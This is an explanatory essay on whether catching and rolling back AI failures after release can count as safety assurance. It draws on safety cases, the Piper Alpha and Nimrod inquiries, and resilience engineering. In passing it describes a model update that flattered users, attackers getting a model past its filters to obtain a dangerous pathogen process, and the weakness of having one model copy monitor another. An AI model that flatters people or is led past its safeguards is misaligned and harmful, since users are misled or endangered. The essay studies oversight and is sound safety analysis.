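# Detect-and-revert and confidence before release: when catching and reversing AI failures counts as safety assurance

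## What detect-and-revert is and what assurance asks of it

Detect-and-revert is a way to limit the harm from a deployed AI system. The developer releases the system, watches it in use and, when it fails, quickly undoes or restricts the deployment. The practice is routine in web software, where a company may change its service twenty times a day and restore the previous version whenever a change breaks something. It suits AI models that a company runs on its own servers, because every request passes through machines the company controls.

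Some developers now offer detect-and-revert as a reason to regard a model as safe enough to release. The argument has some merit, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything that millions of people will ask of it, and new dangers can arise after testing. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response plan for advanced models, points out that users may attach new tools to a model or discover new ways to misuse it, and that a developer may ship small updates without a new assessment. But in older industries where lives are at stake, such as nuclear power, the operator has to give good reasons for believing a plant is safe before it starts running.

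### One failure from start to finish

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant that handles ten million conversations a day. At nine on Monday morning it installs an updated model. The update is better in most respects, but in about one conversation in 100,000 it tells someone to take twice the safe dose of a common medicine. That is about a hundred people a day, too few to show up on any chart of complaints. At three on Tuesday afternoon, a pharmacist writes to the company after a customer shows her the answer, and a support worker passes the message on. By ten on Wednesday morning an engineer has reproduced the error, and an authorized manager orders a rollback, which returns a deployed system to an earlier version. The old model is back on every server at two that afternoon.

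The response time, measured from the start of the failure until the correction takes effect, is 53 hours. In that time the assistant has given the wrong dose about 220 times. The rollback stops it from giving the wrong dose again, but doesn't help people who have already swallowed the tablets, or who wrote the dose down and will take it next month. The company may be able to trace and warn some of them, but that is a separate task that takes longer than restoring the model.

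The company was unaware of the problem for 30 of the 53 hours, spent 19 investigating and deciding what to do, and took 4 to roll back. A developer who advertises a four-hour rollback may be telling the truth, but that figure leaves out the time needed to detect a failure and decide how to respond.

The usual corrections are to block or limit certain users, switch off some of the model's functions, restore the old version, or withdraw the model altogether. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update made the model flatter people. O'Brien and colleagues describe correction as part of a longer cycle of preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. To prepare, the developer works out in advance what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that trigger a correction, and decides who may order one.

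They also imagine two incidents of their own, both less straightforward than a wrong dose. In one, a company raises the hourly limit on prompts, which lets users build agents that run on the model without interruption. The company learns from investigative journalists that a political faction has been using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. It restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services, and cannot lift it again for several months. In the other, attackers get a model past its filters and obtain, among other things, a process for developing airborne rabies. The company rightly withdraws the model, but the instructions are still in circulation.

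All of this assumes that the developer controls the model. Once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy, and O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their plan because nobody could enforce most of the restrictions. AI agents raise a different problem because they send messages, move money and change files, and restoring an earlier version of the model does not undo those actions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, therefore recommends examining an agent's actions before they have any outside effect, which is closer to prevention than to reversal.

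### Exposure and staged rollout

The harm from failures depends on how often the system fails, how long each failure lasts and the level of exposure. Exposure is the amount of real use, counted in people, conversations or actions, in which a failure could do harm. A developer can limit exposure with a staged rollout, releasing the system to a small share of users first and then to more as evidence comes in.

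Software engineers call the small first release a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run large online services, gives the example of a faulty new version that fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives only 5% of the traffic, the failure rate across the whole service is 1%. By the same calculation, a chat company that had given its new model to 5% of users would have handed out about 11 wrong doses over those 53 hours instead of 220.

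In this calculation, Google assumes that detection and rollback take about as long with a canary as without one. That is reasonable for a fault that affects one request in five, since even a small sample will reveal it in minutes. But if a fault affects one conversation in 100,000, a canary of this size produces only five wrong answers a day, and the pharmacist may not write until the following month. Developers can automate part of the monitoring, but only for problems they thought to measure. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, describes staged releases with rollback triggers such as an alert about leaked data or an abnormal pattern of tool use.

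Google's engineers treat the canary as an addition to earlier checks. They write that by the time a release is ready, testing should already have given "reasonable confidence" that it is safe. They say that releasing a defect everywhere at once "might be acceptable" for a team that can find and fix it quickly, but they recommend the canary as the safer course. They are mostly concerned with web requests that fail or run slowly, which the user can usually retry.

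### A promise and a claim

Assurance requires more than a company's promise to fix any problem fast. *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a joint vocabulary maintained by the international standards bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". In this vocabulary, a claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a well-defined property for a stated period and under stated conditions. It also bounds the uncertainty about whether the property will stay within those limits. The case for the claim must be auditable, so that another person can examine the evidence and reasoning and reach their own judgment.

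The chat company could state its commitment as a promise or as a claim. The promise would be that if the assistant gives dangerous advice, the company will correct it immediately. The claim would be that, over the next six months on the consumer service, the company will correct at least 95% of faults that produce dangerous medical advice before the advice reaches 50 people.

Nobody can test the promise until something has gone wrong, and even then people would argue about what "immediately" means. An outsider can test the claim now by asking how the company would learn of a wrong dose, planting a few wrong answers to see whether anyone raises an alarm, and demanding a practice rollback on a Sunday night. The claim would fail these checks even if the company made it sincerely, because at a hundred wrong answers a day the fiftieth person gets one at about nine on Monday evening, eighteen hours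 before the pharmacist writes her letter.

DNV, a Norwegian company that sells certification and assurance services, makes a similar distinction for engineering teams. DNV's *AssuranceOps* counts canary releases, monitoring, rollback and incident response among the things that good AI teams already do, but holds that running a model reliably this way is different from demonstrating that the system is safe. It compares assurance to a court case, in which a lawyer needs a claim, evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. The distinction is sound, though DNV has an obvious commercial interest in it. DNV also accepts monitoring logs as evidence, so a working detect-and-revert loop can supply part of an assurance argument but cannot replace one.

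The standard's definition allows a claim about the future, since it includes the words "has been or will be achieved". The important point is when the grounds for the claim must be available. ISO/IEC/IEEE observe that people generally require grounds before they depend on a system, and require stronger ones the more they depend on it. The same document does not cover the assurance of services in continuous operation, and a hosted chat assistant can fairly be described as such a service. Its definitions therefore help to frame a detect-and-revert claim but do not settle how to support one.

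### Safety cases and ex-ante confidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes its version from a Ministry of Defence standard that requires the argument to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the most capable general-purpose models and divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

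They also insist that a safety case be about outcomes. A developer cannot just say that it tested the model with the best available methods, because that describes a procedure and does not show that the result is safe. Saying "We have a rollback team on call" is not enough for the same reason.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an example in which the developer has to show that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The description of the deployment includes monitoring, with an AI assistant flagging suspicious activity to a member of staff, but the safety argument relies on the model being incapable of serious harm. A developer who wanted to rely on detect-and-revert would have to include the monitoring in the argument, with evidence that the assistant flags suspicious activity and that the member of staff reads the flag in time and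 can act on it.

A safety case traditionally aims at ex-ante confidence, which is justified belief, held before anyone is exposed to the risk, that the risk is below a stated level. Work on the safety case continues after release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they take the system out of service. Both camps therefore favour monitoring. They disagree about how far the decision to release can rely on the prospect of detecting and reversing failures later.

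Confidence before release is also hard to get for AI. AISI concedes that nobody yet knows how to write robust arguments that frontier AI systems are safe, and that full and correct safety cases are therefore not yet possible. Being second best is thus not quite enough reason to dismiss detect-and-revert, because the better option may not be available. But a developer without good grounds for release can also wait.

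### The question to settle before release

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that for many risks, most safety progress should come from "observe and mitigate", a strategy of releasing a technology in stages of increasing scope, watching for harm, and tightening the safeguards where harm appears. They reject this strategy as insufficient for severe harms, meaning those large enough to significantly harm humanity, because it would be unacceptable to wait for such an event before deciding how to respond. They count human extinction as severe and a self-driving car crash as not severe, and leave it to society to draw the line between them. A great many harms from AI fall between those two examples.

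For any harm in the gap, can a developer justify, before release, the claim that it will detect and reverse failures of a given kind before the harm passes a stated limit, and with what evidence? Relying on detect-and-revert therefore still requires ex-ante confidence, but less of it in the model and more in the developer's own ability to notice and undo what the model does.

"We will fix it fast" is a prediction that depends on four steps. Someone has to notice the failure, the news has to reach a person who can act, the correction has to take effect, and it has to work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, warns that detection without usable authority to intervene may leave a hazard unaddressed. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four succeed together only about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9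 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Researchers have measured the last step in at least one setting. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes software that manages upgrades to AI agents with physical bodies and returns them to the previous version when an upgrade goes bad. Its experiment disturbed the agents after an upgrade, for instance with noisy sensors and delayed movements, and the software attempted 48 rollbacks in each run. About 80% succeeded. Even after a rollback, the agents recovered only part of their earlier performance at their tasks. The 80% figure shouldn't be applied to a chat service, where restoring an old model is much simpler, but the experiment shows that even a system built to perform rollbacks can fail at them.

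Anyone judging a detect-and-revert claim can ask six questions in order. What does the developer claim, and how quickly must a failure be corrected for the claim to be true? Which harms would remain after the correction? How likely is anyone to notice a failure, and how soon? Will the recovery mechanism work when needed, including the people, authority, tools and safe earlier state it depends on? Do the answers still hold against someone who looks for weaknesses and changes method when one weakness is fixed? How much evidence for all this can the developer gather while exposure is still small?

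## Why safety cases require confidence before exposure

On 6 July 1988, an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, set off a series of fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. The British government appointed a judge, Lord Cullen, to investigate. He traced the disaster to poor communication and weak management at Occidental, the company that ran the platform. Its senior managers had been "too easily satisfied" that the platform was safe. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented Cullen's findings to Parliament in 1990 (Hansard, 1990).

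Piper Alpha had emergency equipment, but Frank Dobson, who replied for the opposition, said that life rafts would not inflate, the automatic fire pumps were on manual control, and pipelines kept feeding gas to the fire. Nobody told the men in the living quarters to escape however they could, an order that might have saved many of them. There had been a warning in 1987, when Occidental's permit system, which controls who may work on which equipment, broke down and a worker died. The company paid a fine and, according to Dobson, left its arrangements unchanged.

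Cullen's main recommendation was that every operator write a safety case and submit it to a regulator. A new installation would not be allowed to start work until the regulator had accepted its case. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which took over offshore safety, the government agreed and the new regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. Today an operator in British waters must normally submit the case at least six months before production begins.

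Safety cases predate Cullen's work. The British nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). The regulator would set goals, and the people who built and ran a plant would work out how to meet them, because detailed rules tend to fall behind a fast-changing technology, which is also a good reason to use this approach for AI.

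### Why the argument has to come first

The rule exists partly because whoever creates a risk should have to show that it is acceptable. Wakeham told Parliament that responsibility for safety "has always been, and will always remain, with the operator". The operator profits from the installation and knows it better than any inspector. Before Cullen, a platform kept running unless an inspector found something wrong, and Dobson said there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. A safety case reverses that default, so a platform doesn't start if nobody knows whether its life rafts will inflate.

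Operators do not have to prove that a system is perfectly safe. British regulators ask them to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". As Feakins and colleagues explain, this means an operator may go ahead with some risk remaining if the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

A second reason is consent, because releasing a system to learn how it fails makes its users test subjects. A volunteer in a drug trial learns the risks first and can leave. In the example of the wrong medicine dose, the customer did not know that the chat company had just changed the model, and if the tablets were for a child, the child had no say. Habli and colleagues want developers to show that the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, understand and accept the trade-offs. On this view, a regulator's approval partly substitutes for consent that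 nobody could collect from millions of people. A staged rollout to a random 5% of users exposes fewer people, but still without asking them. Releasing first to informed volunteers would come closer to consent, but bystanders still would not have agreed to the risk.

The third reason is that some first failures do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. The oil industry learned a great deal from Cullen's inquiry, but only after 167 people had died. Google DeepMind rejects "observe and mitigate" for severe harms, as described above, for the same reason. Smaller failures sometimes come first and serve as warnings, but Occidental had such a warning in 1987 and the disaster still followed. A long run without any failure is also weak evidence about rare events.

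These reasons are stronger when the potential harm is more serious. The third has no force when a failure is small and easy to undo. For example, few people would demand consent before a shop tests a new checkout page. Habli and colleagues accordingly expect more detailed argument and evidence for systems that are more critical, novel and uncertain. But the developer has the burden of proof even when the potential harm is small, so a developer who says that its failures are reversible still has to show that they are.

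### How recovery counts as evidence

Safety cases require confidence before exposure, but they allow for the possibility of failure. Cullen wanted each one to cover a temporary refuge, evacuation, escape and rescue, all of which matter only once something has gone badly wrong. British offshore law now also requires an estimate of how effective the operator's response to an oil spill would be. The operator must therefore include recovery in the argument and assess it before work begins.

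Nuclear engineers have developed this idea furthest, and they call it defence in depth. Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describe it as overlapping layers of protection, so that if one fails, another compensates for or corrects the failure before anyone is harmed. The agency distinguishes five levels. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, lists the first as preventing departures from normal operation and the second as detecting and controlling them. Detect-and-revert belongs mainly at the second level. The later levels deal with accidents, then severe accidents, and finally radioactive material that has already escaped.

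Vitázková and Cazzoli (2014), writing on nuclear risk, note that an operator has to demonstrate that these layers provide enough margin to prevent or limit a release of radioactivity. Assessors using the method in the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) consider what could stop the safety functions from working at each of the five levels, and how that could happen.

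Safety layers can fail together. If two independent layers each fail once in 100 times, both fail once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01). But if a power cut disables both once in 1,000 times, they fail together at least ten times as often. An AI developer that uses one copy of a model to monitor another runs a similar risk, because if one copy gets a drug dose wrong, the copy checking it may miss the mistake.

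A good second layer does not excuse a weak first one. Similarly, according to slides from the IAEA, keeping the levels independent of each other does not remove the need for independent backups within a level. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* lists as one common factor in major accidents that companies put their main effort into recovering from bad events, or investigating them, instead of designing safety in from the start.

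Relying on recovery to make up for a weak first layer is dangerous because more frequent faults lead to more uncorrected failures. If a recovery mechanism fails once in every 100 times it is needed, a system with one serious fault a year will have an uncorrected failure about once a century. With 100 serious faults a year and the same mechanism, it will have one about once a year. In principle, a developer could compensate with a recovery mechanism 100 times as reliable, but the developer would then need far stronger evidence for a mechanism that it has probably used only a few times.

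### When the safety case is only paperwork

Nimrod XV230, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out. A safety case finished the year before had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

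Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers", according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, described how this happened. The Ministry of Defence had handed the whole job to the aircraft's original manufacturers. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base took no part, and very few knew the document existed. The manufacturers failed to deal properly with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. They did not address the missing fire protection, although fuel and very hot pipes lay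 close together. The handover took place during a PowerPoint session.

A safety case that persuades people to stop worrying about a dangerous aircraft might be worse than none, which is a serious objection to the whole tradition. Haddon-Cave agreed that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" in this way, and called the result "paper safety". But he still considered them invaluable when used properly, and recommended that the ministry keep them. He wanted the military to write shorter ones itself, with front-line crews playing a major part. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe.

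The ministry rejected risk cases, as Feakins and colleagues note, but kept using safety cases. According to Defence Equipment & Support, the part of the ministry that buys and maintains equipment, the inquiry led to a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. The regulator's manual on safety cases for aircraft, *MASSC*, has a chapter on the Nimrod case and other common pitfalls.

Paper safety can also undermine a detect-and-revert claim. A developer may have a detailed rollback plan that the engineers on duty have never read, much as the crews had never heard of the Nimrod safety case. Anyone judging the claim can ask those engineers what they are supposed to do under the plan.

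### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more general criticism. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examined safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill led many people to recommend them for the United States. Leveson summed up her objections in a 2014 post to a mailing list for safety engineers. She wrote that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and that reviewers have the same bias. She thought most of the published safety cases she had seen were wrong as a result.

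She preferred detailed rules based on past accidents and pointed out that civil aviation, which uses such rules, has one of the best safety records of any industry. She also doubted that a regulator could find enough experts to judge every kind of argument a company might offer. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs, while the United States had about 60 for 3,500 installations.

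Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil for the British government in the decade after Piper Alpha, answered Leveson's 2011 paper in detail in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and says this is why the British and Australian systems rely on a strong regulator to challenge each case. He adds that detailed rules also rest on an unproven claim, that anyone who follows them will be safe. Leveson had written that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that North Sea figures do not support her claim. He also cites a review for the HSE that reported that some companies had never examined their operations so systematically until they had to write a safety case.

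Wilkinson helped to build both systems, so he is not a neutral source, but neither side has good data. Major accidents are rare and have many causes, which makes it hard to tell whether safety cases prevent them. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, admit that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

In a newer reply, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) accepts Leveson's criticism and proposes that safety case writers stop after each step of the argument to look for challenges to that step. A challenge can rebut a claim with evidence that it is false, or undercut it by showing that the evidence offered does not support it.

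Suppose the chat company claims that it will catch dangerous medical advice before the advice reaches 50 people, and its evidence is six months of monitoring without an alarm. A record of an earlier error that reached 220 people would rebut the claim. Discovering that the monitoring software never checks doses would undercut it. The claim might still be true, but six months without an alarm would no longer be a reason to believe it. Developers who rely on detection need this second kind of challenge most, because there would be no alarms whether the system never failed or the monitor missed every failure.

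Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump but does not test whether it reduces bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Letting developers be the only critics of their own arguments would be unwise, and Hawkins also includes an independent review.

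### How the method reached frontier AI

Researchers began applying safety cases to the most capable AI models in 2024. Feakins and colleagues trace the field to two papers from that year, by Buhl and colleagues and by Clymer and colleagues. Both papers cited the method's use in older industries. AISI made safety cases a research programme that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies.

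Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Most of the AI safety cases they examined focus on whether a finished model shows dangerous abilities in tests just before release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that the final tests are only part of the argument. An AI developer could likewise explain how it chose training data to limit what a model knows about weapons, and how it will manage the remaining risk until it retires the model. They warn that an argument that only confirms a decision to release could become another case of paper safety.

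Clymer and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes, which they define as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues also criticize this choice, asking whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage gets that large. The threshold matters for detect-and-revert because the failures that a developer can most plausibly catch and reverse, such as a model flattering its users, fall well below it.

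Habli and colleagues object that these safety cases examine a model's abilities apart from the setting where people will use it. Their alternative, the BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded"), treats the argument about a general-purpose model as one part of a larger safety case. Other parts cover the ethical trade-offs and the whole system around the model, including monitoring and human oversight. A detect-and-revert claim would go in the part about the whole system. The same model with the same four-hour rollback is much more dangerous when it recommends doses to nurses than when it writes dialogue for a game.

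Both criticisms come from York, where researchers have worked on safety cases for decades, and Ibrahim Habli is an author of both. They give good reasons to think that AI developers have left out important parts of the method. They give weaker support for the claim that adding those parts would make AI safer, because the evidence from other industries is so limited.

Traditional safety cases may also not be enough for AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that these cases depend on a stable design with known ways of failing. Developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after people start to use it. For many tasks, they have no agreed set of right answers to test it against. A supplier may also change its model without telling the companies that build on it, and those companies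 may have no earlier version to go back to.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose safety cases that developers keep updating with results from testing and live monitoring. The updates would help with failures nobody foresaw, but the first users would still be using the system before any live results came in. If a list of hazards cannot be complete at release, the developer's argument for release also has to include what it could do about a failure not on the list.

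## The case that the ability to recover is itself safety

One school of thought holds that safety depends mostly on coping well with surprises, because no list of hazards is ever complete, and that a society makes itself less safe by trying to prevent every surprise. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for this view in the 1970s and 1980s.

### Trial without error

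In March 1979 a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Wildavsky had recently published an article arguing that avoiding all risk is the greatest risk, and the accident seemed to refute him. He defended the article in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the magazine American Scientist.

He wrote that people learn by trial and error, but that some critics of new technology now wanted to allow trials only with a guarantee against error. The steam engine would never have met that condition. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable. They improve because people use them and find the faults, so fewer trials leave more faults hidden.

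He added that proving no harm will occur is extremely expensive, because someone has to rule out one hypothetical danger after another. *Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs* (Clark, 1980) compares this search to a witch hunt. An inquisitor could always torture a suspect again, and a toxicologist who finds nothing at parts per billion can test at parts per trillion. Neither has a rule for when to stop if they keep finding nothing. A safety case reduces this problem by setting a level of acceptable risk, though nobody has settled how much testing is enough to show that an AI model meets it.

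Wildavsky also thought that precautions use up resources people will need when something unexpected happens. A precaution guards against one imagined danger, while money, knowledge and a variety of options help with almost any. He wanted a country to keep several sources of energy, including nuclear and solar power, so it could cope if one failed. The same reasoning counts against having a hundred million people rely on a single AI model, even one its developer can quickly roll back.

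He called this general ability resilience, "the capacity to respond to the unexpected by overcoming difficulties after they occur". The alternative, which he called anticipation, is to find and prevent dangers beforehand.

### When Wildavsky preferred prevention

Wildavsky never proposed relying on resilience alone. He wrote in the 1979 letter that doing so would overload people's ability to respond, and that he would still guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils. A year earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) considered a society so fragile that the slightest error could cause a catastrophe. Such a society would need to anticipate the difficulties it could not recover from, though it might exhaust itself preparing for disasters that never came.

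His 1988 book, *Searching for Safety*, turned these remarks into a theory. According to Short's review, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If only one of these conditions holds, he thought they should rely more on resilience, because preventive measures may do more harm than good. If neither holds, he considered resilience clearly better.

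The wrong medicine dose meets both conditions for anticipation. Anyone who lets a chat assistant answer medical questions can predict that it will sometimes get a dose wrong, and can check its answers against a pharmacy reference before release. By Wildavsky's own test, the company should have focused on preventing this failure. The incident that O'Brien and colleagues imagined, in which a political faction used AI agents to destabilise a government, is a better example for resilience, because few people would have predicted that a higher limit on prompts would lead to it.

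Wildavsky's strongest evidence was that society has become safer while constantly introducing new hazards. He inferred that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short thinks this goes too far. Scientists discovered many of the hazards through research and careful monitoring, and public health improved partly because governments did more to prevent harm than Wildavsky would have liked. The historical record therefore supports using both prevention and trial and error, and doesn't show that trial and error produced most of the gains in safety.

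Short also objects that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across a whole society and paid little attention to who received which. Wildavsky accepted that the stability of the whole depends on its parts taking risks. That is easier to accept when the parts are companies competing in a market than when they are people asking about medicine. The 220 people who received the wrong dose bore the harm of a failure whose lessons mainly benefit later users.

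### Safety-I and Safety-II

Wildavsky wrote about whole societies, but resilience engineering applies a similar idea to organisations such as hospitals and air traffic control centres. The field studies how systems anticipate, monitor, respond to and learn from disturbance. Erik Hollnagel, one of its founders, co-wrote *From Safety-I to Safety-II* for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The paper distinguishes two ways of thinking about safety.

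Safety-I is the view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong. People who hold it investigate accidents, then remove the causes or add barriers. Safety-II is the view that safety means as many things as possible going right under varying conditions. People who hold it also study ordinary work to learn how it succeeds and what might make it fail.

Airlines made about 37.5 million flights in 2012 and had 75 accidents, or one for every 500,000. An investigator who studies only the accidents learns little about why the other flights arrived safely. According to EUROCONTROL, they did so because pilots, controllers and engineers constantly adjusted their work to conditions that no manual could fully describe. Rules that prevented those adjustments might cause accidents. Safety-I, the approach that defines safety as the absence of accidents, also makes success hard to demonstrate,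 because a perfectly safe system would have no accidents to count.

This seriously challenges the idea that an organisation can establish safety once, by analysing a design. If a system and its surroundings keep changing, even a correct analysis will go out of date, and people will need to notice the change and deal with it. On this view, the ability to recover is part of what makes the system safe.

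Hollnagel (2010) divides resilience into four abilities: responding effectively to regular and irregular conditions, monitoring short-term developments and threats, learning correctly from past events, and anticipating long-term threats and opportunities. Hollnagel (2017) says an organisation needs all four to function under both expected and unexpected conditions.

The chat company did poorly on most of them. It responded within a day of hearing from the pharmacist, but its monitoring missed the wrong doses for 30 hours, and it had not anticipated that a medical question might need a separate check. If it does nothing after the rollback to learn from the failure, its next update could contain the same fault.

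### Four meanings of resilience

People who praise resilience often mean different things by it. Woods (2015), another founder of resilience engineering, sorted the uses of the word into four concepts. The chat company would need quite different measures for each.

| Meaning of resilience | What it could mean for the chat company |
|---|---|
| Rebound, or returning to normal after a shock | Restoring the old model |
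| Robustness, or withstanding a wider range of disturbances | Checking every dose, so that the model's mistakes do not reach users |
| Graceful extensibility, or stretching to meet a surprise instead of collapsing | Giving staff the authority and spare time to handle a failure that no plan covers |
| Continued adaptability, or building networks that can keep adapting as conditions change | Maintaining contacts with pharmacists and hospitals who can report problems with future models |

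Rollback belongs in the first row, while Woods's work mostly concerns the third. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, he calls a system brittle if its performance collapses when events push it past its limits. He thinks most systems are more brittle than the people responsible for them realise. A developer with a well-rehearsed rollback could still be brittle in this sense, for example if the previous model had the same fault and nobody had planned for that.

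### How the argument reached AI

OpenAI calls its version of the argument iterative deployment. It releases increasingly capable systems and uses what it learns from each one to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, bases this strategy on the expectation that AI will progress continuously, so that today's system is a good guide to the next one. In that case, OpenAI writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If artificial general intelligence (AGI) were instead to arrive in a sudden leap, developers would need to treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to justify. OpenAI says it took that approach in 2019, when it initially held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

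The conclusion requires both usefulness and danger to grow gradually, and danger may not. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a harmful task right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task about 12% of the time. An improved model with a 99% success rate per step completes it about 82% of the time. A developer that had watched people use the first model would have seen mostly failed attempts. OpenAI itself gives a related warning that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

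OpenAI says the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it may restrict some future models to secure settings or trusted users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) calls testing before release essential, but argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It therefore recommends that developers combine tests with limited release, close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. This is more defensible than relying only on quick fixes after release, and close to what Hollnagel's four abilities would require.

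The dispute is about what a developer should do when the evidence is unclear. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticised the 2025 document soon after it appeared, saying it subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That would reverse the burden of proof in a safety case. The document does not state such a rule, and it mentions criteria that a model must meet before release. But a company that believes release makes AI safer has a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to release in doubtful cases.

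Others, such as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, use resilience to mean something that society has rather than something a developer has. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to transform society over decades, as earlier technologies did, and recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They argue that if they are right, drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse. Because policymakers cannot be sure who is right, Narayanan and Kapoor also want them to prioritize reducing the uncertainty.

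A hospital that can treat patients during a cyberattack is resilient in this sense. Its backup systems work whichever AI model the attackers used, even one that anyone can download and nobody can withdraw. Society's resilience can therefore make up for a developer's inability to roll back, but it is not evidence that the developer can. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also uses the word in the broader sense. It describes "AI resilience" as whatever society could put in place to anticipate, withstand, adapt to and recover from disruption by AI, and compares it to the seatbelts that helped make cars broadly beneficial. Like seatbelts, these measures help only if they are in place before something goes wrong.

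Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast matters because hospitals and governments need years to build defences. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on an internet forum, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. It still allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, since strong defences would be even more urgent if AI were not normal. People who disagree about the speed of change can therefore agree on building resilience while still disagreeing about whether to release a particular model before the defences are ready.

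### What a rollback leaves out

Safety-II supports detect-and-revert less than their shared vocabulary suggests. Rollback is one form of response, and response is one of four abilities. In its white paper, EUROCONTROL states that making things go right "cannot be done by responding alone", because a response only corrects what has already happened. It recommends that organisations intervene earlier, when problems have had less time to spread and take less effort to fix. It describes waiting for something to go wrong and then responding as the Safety-I approach, so a developer who releases a model and waits for complaints is closer to the approach Hollnagel criticises than to the one he recommends.

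Safety-II also assumes that skilled people are present to adjust the work as it happens. An air traffic controller can see that two aircraft are getting too close and redirect one of them. When a chat assistant answers a question about medicine, no employee checks the answer before the customer reads it. The pharmacist who noticed the wrong dose was doing the sort of work Hollnagel has in mind, but she noticed it by chance and had to write a letter to reach the company. A developer that wanted to apply Safety-II would find people like her, learn which errors they already correct, and give them a quick way to report those errors.

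Anyone who claims that a system is resilient should say what is supposed to recover. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010), in *The Rise of Resilience*, found that researchers disagree about whether resilience operates before or after a shock, and about whether a resilient system must return to its earlier state, only work again, or become stronger than before. The chat service recovers completely once the old model is restored, even if some of its customers have permanent liver damage. The company could truthfully call its service resilient, but that would not show that its customers were safe.

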